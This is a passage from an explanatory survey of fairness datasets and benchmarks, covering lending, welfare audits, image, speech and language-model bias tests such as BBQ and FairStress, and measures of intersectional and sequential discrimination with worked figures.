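Lending has more open data than welfare, but each dataset lacks something different. The public US mortgage file has the lender's decision and the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex, but does not record whether the borrower repaid. The Taiwanese credit-card data record defaults and the customers' sex and age, but cover only people who already had a card. The FICO file of home-equity credit lines has no legally protected attributes. Researchers cannot combine these three datasets because they describe different people. The newer Bank Account Fraud data are synthetic.

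The standard example of selective labels is that lenders can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, and a larger dataset doesn't solve this problem. Suppose, hypothetically, that a lender published these figures for 200,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Approved | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Approved and repaid | 54,000 | 36,000 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 40,000 | 60,000 |

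In both groups, 90% of the approved applicants repaid. Equal opportunity, however, also depends on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

Suppose that half of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid. Then group A had 54,000 + 20,000 = 74,000 creditworthy applicants, and the lender approved 73% of them. Group B had 36,000 + 30,000 = 66,000, and the lender approved 55%. The approval rate for creditworthy applicants was therefore 18 percentage points lower in group B.

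Now suppose instead that only one in ten of the refused applicants in group B would have repaid, while group A stays the same. Group B then had 36,000 + 6,000 = 42,000 creditworthy applicants, and the lender approved 86% of them, which gives group B an advantage of 13 percentage points.

Both versions fit the published figures exactly, and both would still fit if the lender published 200 million records in the same proportions. More records of the same kind would therefore not close the gap in the data, and a researcher who sees a narrow margin of error around a result from accepted applicants may be confident in a wrong result.

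A small random experiment would help much more. If the lender granted loans to 1,000 randomly chosen people it had refused in each group, it would learn the repayment rate of each refused group to within about three percentage points, which is enough to tell the two versions apart. In the second version, however, 500 of the extra borrowers in group A and 900 in group B would default, so lenders have an obvious reason not to run the experiment.

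The same problem limited an audit of a real public system. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education scored students who received a grant for living away from their parents, to decide whose address to check. The score used the student's type of education, age and distance from the parental home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) covers 298,882 students, but only 3,179 of them, about 1%, had a manual review that established whether they were entitled to the grant.

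Holstege and colleagues therefore tested statistical parity, which can be measured without outcomes. They also lacked each student's migration background and had only totals from the national statistics office for each combination of education, age and distance. A clustering method sorted the 2014 students into three groups without using migration background. The table shows how the agency scored each group and the estimated share of its students with a non-European background.

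| Cluster | Classed as high risk | Non-European background (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational students living near their parents | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| University students, mostly living far away | 3% | 10% |

The pattern matches the indirect discrimination for which the Dutch government apologised in 2024. But the auditors could not compare how often the score was wrong for each group, and the student records are not public.

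Sweden's 1,047 random checks produced welfare data free of selective labels, as the 2,000 random loans would for credit in the lending example. Random checks are also easier to justify than random loans, because investigating a correct claim takes some staff time, while a lender that makes a bad loan loses the money. The checks still burden the people investigated. Of the areas covered here, welfare is probably where public bodies could most easily produce such data.

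### Insurance and housing

The catalogue by Fabris and colleagues covers articles up to June 2021, so later releases may have filled some of the gaps it shows in the remaining areas. It lists one dataset under insurance, which consists of Italian car insurance prices quoted for invented driver profiles. Researchers can test directly for unequal treatment by changing a driver's sex or birthplace and seeing whether the price changes. They cannot check whether higher prices reflect higher claims, because the invented drivers have no claims. Insurers hold data on the premiums and claims of actual customers, but these data are not open.

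In housing, the best open dataset is again the US mortgage file, which covers only people who want to buy. For renting, the catalogue has search results from the property site Zillow and from a room-rental service in Barcelona. These can show which listings a site puts first, but not whom a landlord accepted or whether the tenant later paid the rent. Landlords' decisions also produce selective labels, as lending decisions do, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have behaved.

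### Healthcare

The catalogue names about two dozen health datasets, from heart disease and kidney failure to chest X-rays and skin cancer. Researchers mostly use them to test whether a model performs equally well for patients of different races and sexes. This does not require data on a hospital's decisions. A researcher can train a diagnostic model and compare its output with the recorded diagnoses, as long as those diagnoses are correct and the dataset includes the protected attributes.

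Label bias can arise here too: if doctors test one group for a disease less often, the data miss more of its cases.

Data on who receives care are harder to find. The US health-care system that allocated extra help by predicted spending made this kind of decision. The best-known open dataset on hospital patients, Diabetes 130-US Hospitals, records race, sex, age and whether a patient returned within 30 days. It has no record of any hospital using a risk score to choose patients for follow-up care. A researcher can use it to train a model that predicts readmission and compare error rates between groups, but cannot use it to find out whether a real programme reached the patients who needed it.

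### Education

Most open education data describe students after admission. The catalogue has several datasets on student performance, typically from a single institution, and one, Campus Recruitment, on job placement afterwards. The Open University data from England record whether students passed, along with their sex and any disability. These data could be used to test a system that warns tutors about students at risk of failing, but they contain no record of a university acting on such a warning.

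There is less open data on admissions. Fabris and colleagues list two datasets about application processes, Nursery and IIT-JEE, the second named after the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Neither covers the full path from application to graduation. As in lending, outcomes are missing for rejected applicants, since a university sees the grades of the students it admits but never learns how the others would have done there. Unlike in lending, many rejected applicants go on to study elsewhere, so another institution has their results. Linking those records would give an approximate answer, because a pass at one university is not quite equivalent to a pass at another.

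### Transport and logistics

The catalogue includes many transport datasets, but they are of little use for this test. They cover taxi trips in New York and Shanghai, ride-hailing in Chicago and bicycle hire in Seoul, and they describe trips and fares rather than passengers. Researchers can check whether waits are longer or fares higher in some neighbourhoods, and then compare the neighbourhoods' populations. This is a weaker test than comparing passengers, because a disparity between neighbourhoods may not hold between the people who travelled. Trip records also leave out people whose requests no driver accepted, and whether to accept a request may be the decision that matters most.

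Logistics has even less coverage. Le Quy and colleagues named it among the areas that need data, and the catalogue's breakdown has no heading for it. A fairness dataset for a delivery company might record which addresses it offered fast delivery, or how it divided shifts and routes among drivers. Companies must keep some of these records to run their business, so the problem is again probably that the data is closed. A further difficulty is that a delivery address gives little information about the recipient's protected attributes.

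### Ranking and recommendation

Search engines and recommendation systems determine what people see in several of these areas, from job advertisements to property listings. Their logs are enormous but often lack protected attributes because users never gave them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that only 14% of teenage users on Meta's platforms share a complete profile. The usual remedy is to infer the attribute from behaviour, as in FairJob.

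A synthetic benchmark avoids the problem by assigning the attribute. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) offers 4,019 freelancer profiles in five languages, including 669 "counterfactual twins" for testing the effect of a profile's presented gender. It scores every profile's relevance to each of 200 short search queries and 200 longer project descriptions, for a total of 1,607,600 scores. A company can use it to check whether its search engine ranks a woman's profile below the profile's counterfactual twin. The dataset cannot show which freelancers clients hired or whether those clients were satisfied.

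The table applies the three-part test to the most useful open dataset in each area.

| Area | Open dataset | Decision | Later outcome | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Djinni CVs | No | No | Some, where the CV mentions them |
| Job advertising | FairJob | Advertisements shown | Clicks only | Gender guessed from shopping |
| Healthcare | Diabetes 130-US Hospitals | No use of a risk score | Return within 30 days | Race, sex, age |
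| Welfare | Swedish benefit checks | Yes, for people investigated | Mistake found or not | One characteristic per file |
| Credit | Taiwanese credit-card customers | Accepted customers only | Default | Sex, age |
| Insurance | Italian car insurance | Price quoted | No | Yes, for invented drivers |
| Housing | US mortgage applications | Approval or refusal | No | Race, ethnicity, sex |
| Education | Open University students | No | Pass or fail | Sex, disability |
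| Transport | Taxi and ride-hailing trips | Completed trips only | No | No |
| Logistics | None in the catalogue | No | No | No |

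## Images, speech and language models

Researchers need a bank's cooperation to obtain records of its lending decisions, but they can photograph people, record voices and write prompts themselves. The right answer is also often easier to establish, because people can mark the faces in photographs and transcribe recordings they understand, so selective labels are rarely a problem. But it is hard to know which groups the people in a picture or recording belong to, and to separate the effect of group membership from the effects of lighting, posture or a poor microphone.

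Text allows a cleaner test because a researcher can change only the name and compare a language model's answers, as in the CV experiments on hiring. However, there is no real outcome to check the answers against.

### Photographs of people

*The 28 Computer Vision Datasets Used in Algorithmic Fairness Research* (LaChance and Fabris, 2022) describes the image collections that fairness researchers used between 2014 and May 2021. Several contain no people, only handwritten digits, geometric shapes or office supplies. The general-purpose collection MS-COCO may have been the only usable source for research on how well models recognise body poses.

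In many of the collections that do show people, annotators or software guessed their race or gender. Crowd workers and a model labelled the roughly 100,000 faces in FairFace, and two other datasets took their racial categories from commercial face-analysis software. Such guesses can distort a fairness test. A dim photograph may lead an annotator to misjudge a person's skin tone and may also make the face harder to detect, so the same flaw affects both the group label and the model's error rate. Some collections also had legal or ethical problems. IBM took down Diversity in Faces after a class-action lawsuit, and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M is also offline, but researchers still use withdrawn datasets and others derived from them.

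Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to avoid these faults. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people agreed to this use, were paid, and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Annotators outlined faces, bodies and clothing and marked as many as 33 points on each body. Researchers can use FHIBE to test models on eight tasks, including detecting faces, estimating poses and verifying that two photographs show the same person. They can also use it to test models that answer questions about pictures.

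The table compares FHIBE with four other public datasets. Casual Conversations is a pair of video collections from Meta. The regional figures for FACET and MIAP are estimates.

| | FHIBE | Casual Conversations v1 | Casual Conversations v2 | FACET | MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images or videos | 10,318 | 45,186 | 26,467 | 31,702 | 13,762 |
| People | 1,981 | 3,011 | 5,567 | Unknown | Unknown |
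| Africa | 44.7% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 0% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 49.8% | 36.2% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4.2% | 0% | 42.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| North America | 6.0% | 100% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 42.8% |

FHIBE does well in the areas where the other datasets are weakest, but it is not balanced. Only about 450 of its images come from Europe, and older people are underrepresented. Its participants are also less varied than the number of countries suggests. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) states that everyone had to pass an English test, and that residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four US states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington) could not take part. Participants could report a disability, but Sony publishes this only as a total, so researchers cannot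 use FHIBE to check whether a pose estimator fails people with a disability. The terms of use also forbid training models on the images, except to detect or reduce bias.

Xiang and colleagues ran existing models on FHIBE. The models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people aged 50 or over, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. Individual models broke this pattern. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on a group of light-skinned men of African ancestry, while another detector, MTCNN, did worst on a group of European men with darker skin. (The dataset records pronouns, so "men" here means people who use "he".)

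Detailed annotations also helped explain some disparities. Face verification was less accurate for people who use "she" pronouns, and Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. Making the model less sensitive to hair might therefore work better than collecting more photographs of women.

Models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but more accurate for lighter skin on FACET. For one of these models, Xiang and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible. Among images that showed most of the body, the difference between skin tones was no longer statistically significant. A researcher with FACET alone, or with FHIBE but no body annotations, could easily have attributed an effect of posture and framing to skin tone.

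They also tested two older models that link pictures with text. CLIP, which matches images to captions, chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. They asked BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, what crime the person in a photograph had committed. The correct response is that a photograph cannot show this, but the model sometimes gave toxic answers, and did so more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

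### Recorded speech

A speech dataset needs the recording, a transcript, and details of the speaker such as age, sex, first language and accent. The usual measure of a transcription system is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substitutes, drops and inserts, and N is the number of words the speaker said. A fairness test compares this rate across groups of speakers.

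Mozilla's Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud in many languages, is one open dataset for such tests. Speakers can choose whether to state their age, sex and accent, so comparisons cover only those who did. Casual Conversations contains speech as well as video, but neither version has recordings from Africa or Europe, so researchers cannot use it to test how well a system recognizes Nigerian English, for example.

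Scoring spoken interviews and tests is now an important use of speech models, alongside transcription. In *Accent bias*, Schlosser (2026) reports on a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script. Accent is the likely cause, though people reading the same words may also differ in pace, pitch and recording quality.

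A word error rate might not reveal this disparity, because a system can transcribe every speaker perfectly and still give some of them lower marks. To test a spoken interview system against real decisions, researchers would need recordings of actual interviews and the employers' decisions, and neither Common Voice nor Casual Conversations has these.

### What the tests for language models cover

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, searched academic databases and found 137 candidate datasets. They kept only those whose main purpose is to detect unjustified harm to people or groups, with clear documentation and evidence of use by others. This left 16, although the abstract gives the number of benchmarks as 24. They classify the datasets in five ways:

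- **Structure.** Counterfactual datasets contain nearly identical sentences that differ only in a person's identity or in a stereotype. In prompt-based datasets, the model completes a sentence or answers a question.
- **Source.** The text comes from templates, from existing writing such as Reddit posts, from crowd workers or from an AI model.
- **Languages.** Some datasets are in one language, others in several.
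- **Type of bias.** This covers the group concerned, such as women or a religious minority, and also faults in the dataset itself, such as outdated social norms.
- **Access.** A dataset is either public or restricted.

WinoBias is a typical counterfactual dataset. Each of its 3,160 sentences mentions two people, at least one of them by occupation, and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. A biased model identifies who "she" is more accurately when "she" is the secretary than when "she" is the physician. The dataset uses 40 occupations equally often, which prevents common jobs from dominating the result but also means that an average over WinoBias does not reflect the real workforce.

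Fairness datasets for language models are mostly in English. Of the nine counterfactual datasets that Zhang and colleagues compare in detail, six are only in English, and the other three are English datasets with extensions into languages such as Swedish, French, Filipino and German. All nine cover gender, and three cover nothing else. CrowS-Pairs, with nine kinds of group, and HolisticBias, with 13, have by far the widest coverage, and both include age and disability. Tests of combined attributes are less common, but *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) uses two sets of questions that combine race with either gender or socioeconomic status.

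These datasets are much easier to access than records of real decisions, since most are public and have permissive licences. However, public test questions may be included in the internet text that developers use to train language models. Zhang and colleagues raise this concern about WinoBias.

Text datasets can also have label bias. In a widely used collection of tweets, crowd workers labelled posts in African-American English as offensive nearly twice as often as posts with similar meaning in standard American English. A model whose predictions match these labels would look accurate while repeating the workers' prejudice.

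### Tests of stereotypes

Most of these datasets test whether a model relies on stereotypes that link a group with a trait. The best known is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). In one type of question, a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old try some new software, and the model must identify which of them could not use it. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the older person has relied on a stereotype. Other versions of the question include the missing fact, to check that the model doesn't answer "unknown" every time.

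Nearly every major report that developers publish about a new model includes BBQ, but a high score is now weak evidence that a model is fair. In *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model that answered 79.9% of the questions correctly before any fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on a single example raised this to 92.9%. Putting the same example in the prompt, without training, raised it to 99.0%, above the 96.1% scored by the developer's instruction-tuned version. One example can teach a model when to answer "unknown", but it is unlikely to change what the model associates with old age. Deng and colleagues conclude that a near-perfect BBQ score does not make a model fairer.

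Small changes in wording or layout can also alter the result. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) repeated each BBQ question with the two answer options swapped. Answers from gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, changed on 2.5% to 6.4% of questions, depending on the category. For one smaller model without special training for decisions, the range was 40% to 67%. A test that uses only one order cannot separate bias from the effect of layout in a model that unstable.

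A model's stereotyping can also vary with the setting of the question. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) found that a model that avoids stereotypes about a nurse in San Francisco in 2030 may produce them about a nurse in rural India in 1990. A single score hides such differences because it either averages over settings or covers only one.

### Tests of allocation

In an allocation test, a model chooses, ranks or scores people for something such as a job, a loan or a hospital bed, and the researcher compares the results across groups. Stereotype tests are a poor substitute for this. *HALF* (2025) criticises stereotype tests for ignoring where people use a model and how much harm a biased answer would do, and reports a gap between good benchmark results and readiness for use.

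Researchers have built allocation tests for several kinds of decision:

- *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) tested ten models on hiring tasks with synthetic CVs, changing the applicants' names and extracurricular activities. Besides the selection of candidates, it examined whether the models' summaries of the CVs differed between groups.
- David Rozado made models choose between two people for promotions, college places, layoffs, evictions and deportations, and systematically swapped their gender and ethnicity, as the Manhattan Institute's *New Report* (2026) describes.
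- Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models from five providers decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, when the founders differed only in gender, origin and university.
- *FairLens* (2026) gave eight models that read both pictures and text questions with a harmful option, such as refusing someone an interview or calling them a suspect. It compares how often each group gets the harmful answer. A second measure compares how often the models decline to attach an unsupported label, such as a profession, to people in each group.

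The result of such a test applies only to the version of the model tested. Facchini repeated the audit over 13 months and found a significantly different pattern of bias in a model that the provider still offered under the same name.

### FairStress

On October 20, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US research institute, released *FairStress*, an allocation test that evaluates more than a model's first choice. Its 300 scenarios cover 29 domains, including hiring, lending, healthcare, housing, education and criminal justice. In each scenario, a model chooses between two candidates, for example for an engineering job or the last unit of a scarce medicine.

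In some scenarios, one candidate clearly meets the criteria better. In others, both are strong in ways that are hard to compare, so a fair model should choose each about equally often when their identities are swapped. Each scenario comes in versions that leave out identity, suggest a group through a name, hint at it indirectly, or label it explicitly.

The new element is pressure from a short argument for one of the candidates, which the model reads before it decides. Ai2 calls this argument an adversarial prefix. One example is a claim that a senior leader has privately recommended candidate B. Other prefixes appeal to what most people think, supposed evidence, legal risk or historical disadvantage. Each prefix has a matching version with the same kind of argument for the other candidate.

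Ai2 calls its standard "symmetric fairness". A model should apply the same criteria to everyone, and when the evidence supports a choice, the model should be equally hard to talk out of it whichever group would benefit. For two groups a and b, the second condition is:

P(switch | argument favours a) = P(switch | argument favours b)

The invented figures below show what a test would miss if it measured only first choices. In all 1,000 cases, one candidate is clearly stronger, but the argument favours the weaker one.

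| | Weaker candidate is white | Weaker candidate is Black |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 500 | 500 |
| Chose the stronger candidate without the argument | 480 | 480 |
| Switched to the weaker candidate after the argument | 48 | 120 |
| Switch rate | 10% | 25% |

The model picks the stronger candidate 96% of the time in both columns, so a standard test finds no disparity. But the same argument works two and a half times as often when it favours a Black candidate. (The gap could equally run the other way.)

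Ai2 tested open and commercial models, including its own Olmo, Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Claude and GPT models. Without identity information, the models chose the stronger candidate at nearly the same rate in equivalent versions of a scenario, and split almost evenly when neither candidate was better. As identity became more explicit, their behaviour became less symmetric, and the same arguments were more or less persuasive depending on which group they favoured. Ai2 also found differences in the models' internal activity and in how they explained decisions that involved demographic information.

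Combining all the identities and prefixes turns the 300 scenarios into more than 13 million test cases, or about 43,000 versions of each. This allows fine comparisons within a scenario, but the test still covers only 300 scenarios, about ten per domain on average, so a conclusion about lending or housing could depend on a few unusual stories. Ai2 also offers a subset of 50,000 cases, which costs less to run and was chosen to keep much of the full test's ability to reveal differences.

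Some of the arguments are easier to interpret than others. A senior leader could just as plausibly recommend either candidate, so a model that yields to that argument more often for one group is treating the groups differently without a good reason. An appeal to historical disadvantage is not equally true of every group, so a model that yields to it more often for Black candidates than for white ones may be responding to the facts.

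Ai2 acknowledges that people who favour equity over equal treatment might want a model to take past discrimination into account. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025) objects more broadly to treating everyone identically, because models often fail to recognise when differences between groups matter. A cervical screening programme, for example, should not invite men and women at equal rates. FairStress is of little use for testing such cases, because identity should make no difference in its scenarios.

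*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies models' explanations separately from their decisions. It compares the length, tone, hedging and complexity of explanations across groups, and examines how the wording varies with the decision. Two rejected applicants could get very different explanations, and a short, vague explanation would make the rejection harder to challenge.

### Other languages and social divisions

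A translated English test does not fully cover another country, because prejudices differ between countries. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) studied the stereotypes that models produce in several languages and asked 247 people which were harmful. Every model produced harmful associations. Most of these were specific to one language or shared within a cultural region, and the models were more biased against groups that face prejudice where the prompt's language is spoken. A developer who checks a model only in English would miss many of these associations.

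Some datasets are built around local prejudices. KoBBQ, a Korean adaptation of BBQ, includes questions about a person's home region and education. IndiBias covers caste and religion in India, in English and Hindi. Both are stereotype tests, whereas the allocation tests above mostly vary gender, race, ethnicity or origin. An Indian employer could use IndiBias to check whether a model repeats prejudices about caste, but not whether it ranks an applicant lower because their surname suggests a particular caste.

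## Discrimination on several grounds at once

To learn how its hiring model treats women from a disadvantaged caste, an employer in India would need to know both the caste and the sex of each applicant. *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi, 2023) notes that about a quarter of the discrimination cases people reported in a 2015 European survey involved more than one ground. Researchers can study these cases only if a dataset records the attributes involved, and most datasets record very few.

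### Which grounds the data record

In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) compared the grounds that the law protects with those that researchers study. They compiled protected attributes from eight sources, including human rights charters from several continents, US lending law and EU employment law. They examined 36 tabular datasets and 142 papers published up to June 2021 that used them. They counted each use of a dataset in a paper as a separate experiment, for a total of 280.

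None of the 36 datasets recorded religion, belief or opinion, although all eight sources protect religion. Three datasets recorded disability or a health condition, but no experiment used it as a protected attribute. More datasets recorded wealth or social class, but researchers mostly treated these as the outcome to predict, as in Adult, or as ordinary inputs. When Simson and colleagues checked papers from two 2023 conferences, they found isolated experiments on disability, property and sexual orientation, but none on religion.

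*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) lists 13 popular datasets for studying subgroups. All 13 record gender, 11 record age and 10 record race or ethnicity. None is listed as recording religion or disability.

Newer data have narrowed this gap only slightly. Saldivar and colleagues collected CVs along with each donor's religion and any disability, but few donors reported a disability. Tests of language models cover more grounds, but most concern stereotypes rather than who gets a job or a loan.

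Data protection law explains part of the shortage, but governments also choose not to collect the data. The US census has no question on religion, and the law that makes US lenders report mortgage applications doesn't make them include the applicant's religion. Race is a poor substitute for religion because US statistics have traditionally counted people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white. A lender could therefore turn away Muslim applicants of Arab origin without lowering the measured approval rate of any minority.

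### How small groups disappear from the data

Even when a dataset records an attribute, researchers often discard the smaller groups. COMPAS has six racial categories, including Asian and Native American. Of the 69 papers that used it, 59 gave enough detail for Simson and colleagues to reconstruct how the researchers had handled race. The researchers deleted some of the groups in 38 papers, merged some in 20, and left the data unchanged in one. In 53 papers, only two groups remained.

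Merging small groups keeps everyone in the data but can hide disparities as much as deleting those groups would. If a lender approves 80% of one small group and 20% of another of the same size, the merged group has an unremarkable approval rate of 50%.

One likely reason for these habits is that many fairness methods accept only two groups. The FairGround software that Simson and colleagues later published accommodates such methods. When it reduces a dataset to yes-or-no variables, by default it combines several protected attributes into one two-valued attribute.

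How researchers form the groups can determine which model looks fairest. The nine papers in the 2024 study that used the Bank Marketing data used seven different versions of it. The versions differed in the release of the file, in whether the protected attribute was age, job or marital status, and in where age was divided into groups. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each version and ranked them. The rankings by predictive performance were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. The rankings by equalised odds had an average correlation of only 0.04, so a model's rank on one version was almost useless for predicting its rank on another.

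### Cumulative and intersectional discrimination

In cumulative discrimination, each ground brings its own disadvantage and the disadvantages add up. Roy and colleagues give the example of a minimum height for security jobs. Women are shorter than men on average, and people of some nationalities are shorter than others, so the rule hits women of those nationalities hardest. To measure cumulative discrimination, a researcher calculates the gap for each attribute separately and then combines the gaps, for example by taking the largest:

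F(cumulative) = max(|F₁|, …, |Fₖ|), where Fⱼ = P(Ŷ = 1 | Aⱼ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Aⱼ = 0)

Here A₁ to Aₖ are the protected attributes, such as sex and nationality. Another option is to add the gaps, which requires only a separate file for each attribute. The Swedish welfare data would therefore be enough, even though nobody can link its files.

In intersectional discrimination, the grounds cannot be separated. Some German kindergartens have forbidden teachers to wear headscarves. The ban affects religious Muslim women in particular, and not Muslim men or most other women. The usual measure compares the subgroups with the highest and lowest approval rates:

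F(intersectional) = max P(Ŷ = 1 | s) − min P(Ŷ = 1 | s), over all subgroups s

Testing for discrimination on several grounds at once requires data that records all the relevant attributes for each person. None of the 36 datasets records religion, so none could be used to test for the kind of discrimination in the headscarf case.

The invented figures below show approval rates at three lenders. Each lender has four subgroups of equal size.

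| | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| White women | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Black men | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Black women | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| All men | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| All women | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All white applicants | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| All Black applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Lender C looks fair by sex and by race, but it approves 80% of white men and Black women and only 20% of white women and Black men. The cumulative measure, which considers sex and race separately, is zero, while the intersectional measure, which compares subgroups, is 60 percentage points. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) shows the same pattern with four people. An old man and a young woman get a good outcome, while an old woman and a young man do not. Discrimination is zero when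 measured by age and sex separately, but it is 1, the highest possible value, when measured by subgroup.

Lenders A and B can be told apart only by comparing approval rates for all four subgroups, because their rates by sex and by race are the same and the largest gap between subgroups is 40 points at both. At lender A, women's approval rate is 20 points below men's among both white and Black applicants, which is cumulative discrimination. At lender B, white women are approved at the same rate as white men, but Black women's rate is 40 points below Black men's.

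The difference matters in court because Lender B could answer a claim of sex discrimination by pointing to its treatment of white women, and a claim of race discrimination by pointing to its treatment of Black men. Roy and colleagues report that the European Court of Justice has largely avoided the issue and has once resisted treating intersectional discrimination as a separate type. Spain passed a law in 2022 that explicitly covers it.

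Correcting for one protected attribute can also reduce fairness on another. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) applied 11 fairness-improvement methods to five datasets with two protected attributes each. Targeting one attribute reduced fairness on the other in 57.5% of cases on average, and in 88.3% with the worst method. Results reported only for the targeted attribute would not show this.

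### Sequential discrimination

Sequential discrimination occurs over several incidents or stages, on the same ground or on different ones. In a hiring process, an older woman with a disability might be marked down at the CV review because of her sex, at the assessment because of her disability, and at the interview because of her age. If the data contain only the final decision, this looks like cumulative discrimination, and nobody can tell which stage needs fixing.

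For one attribute, Roy and colleagues use a formula that carries earlier unfairness forward. Let r(t) be the men's pass rate at stage t divided by the women's. Then:

F(t) = r(t) − 1 / [(1 + F(1)) × … × (1 + F(t − 1))]

The first stage has no earlier gap to carry forward, so F(1) = r(1) − 1. In the paper's example, 80% of men and 50% of women pass the CV review, so F(1) = 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6. The assessment then passes men and women at equal rates, but F(2) is still 1 − 1/1.6 = 0.375 because the assessment did not correct the earlier gap. For F(3) to be zero, the interview must accept women at about 2.2 times the men's rate.

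This is more than equal chances over the whole process would require. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, half of those who reach the assessment pass it, and the interviewers accept 20% of the men. If 80 men pass the CV review, 40 pass the assessment and 8 get a job. If 50 women pass the review, 25 pass the assessment, and an interview rate of 32% would also give them 8 jobs. The formula requires 44%, which would give them 11, because it counts the CV gap at the review and again at the assessment. An employer might have reasons to compensate that strongly, but a researcher who only wants to know whether men and women had equal chances should multiply each group's pass rates across the stages.

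Both calculations need a record of the decision at every stage for everyone who reached it, with all their protected attributes. Roy and colleagues looked for such a dataset and found none. The American Community Survey data and a set of records from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo cover several points in time, but neither shows the stages of a decision. Most research on sequential fairness therefore uses synthetic data. The Barcelona job-matching records come closer to what is needed because they include shortlisting and hiring, but they leave out candidates whom the search never showed to staff.

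Sequential data also shrink from stage to stage. If half of a subgroup of 770 applicants passes each of the first two stages, about 190 reach the third, leaving the least evidence about the final decision.

### How many records a small subgroup needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know the gap in approval rates between two subgroups to within five percentage points. With n people in each subgroup and approval rates p₁ and p₂, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

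margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The product p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an approval rate of 50%. A margin of 0.05 then gives n = 0.5 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 770 people in each subgroup.

Small subgroups require large samples. If 5% of applicants belong to an ethnic minority, half of those are women and a fifth of those women have a disability, then minority women with a disability make up 0.5% of all applicants. A random sample must contain 770/0.005 = 154,000 records to include 770 of them.

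The table shows how many such people a random sample of each dataset's size would contain, and how precisely a researcher could measure the gap between two subgroups that small. The sizes of COMPAS, the medical survey and the credit-card data come from Chen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Records | People in a 0.5% subgroup | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 5 | Too few for the formula |
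| COMPAS | 7,214 | 36 | ±23 points |
| US medical survey | 15,830 | 79 | ±16 points |
| Taiwanese credit-card customers | 30,000 | 150 | ±11 points |
| Adult | 48,842 | 244 | ±9 points |
| Size needed | 154,000 | 770 | ±5 points |
| US mortgage applications, 2019 | 3.2 million | 16,000 | ±1 point |

The most popular datasets are all inadequate for studying discrimination on several grounds at once. Larger datasets exist, and the biggest in the FairGround corpus has over 3.2 million records, but a dataset must also record the relevant characteristics. The public mortgage file, for example, includes many Black women but has no information on disability or religion.

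The table also makes the smaller datasets look more adequate than they are, because researchers who train a model must set aside some of the data to test it. Chen and colleagues set aside 30%, which would include about 73 people from a subgroup that makes up 0.5% of Adult. Measures that depend on the outcome require even more records. When Roy and colleagues divided Adult by race, sex and age, the subgroup of young Black women had 555 members, of whom only nine earned more than $50,000. The subgroup's true positive rate is calculated from those nine people alone, so changing one prediction moves it by 11 percentage points.

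Detecting a large gap takes fewer people than measuring it precisely. Suppose a lender approves about half of all applicants, and a subgroup's true approval rate is 15 points below everyone else's. If the subgroup has five members, its measured rate has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of about 22 points, which is larger than the gap itself. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes this as reaching the "resolution limit". A test at the 5% significance level would then detect the gap only about 10% of the time. With 120 members, the standard error falls to about 4.6 points and the test would detect the gap about 91% of the time. A random sample needs 24,000 records to include 120 people from a 0.5% subgroup. Adult is large enough if nobody sets data aside for testing, but COMPAS is too small.

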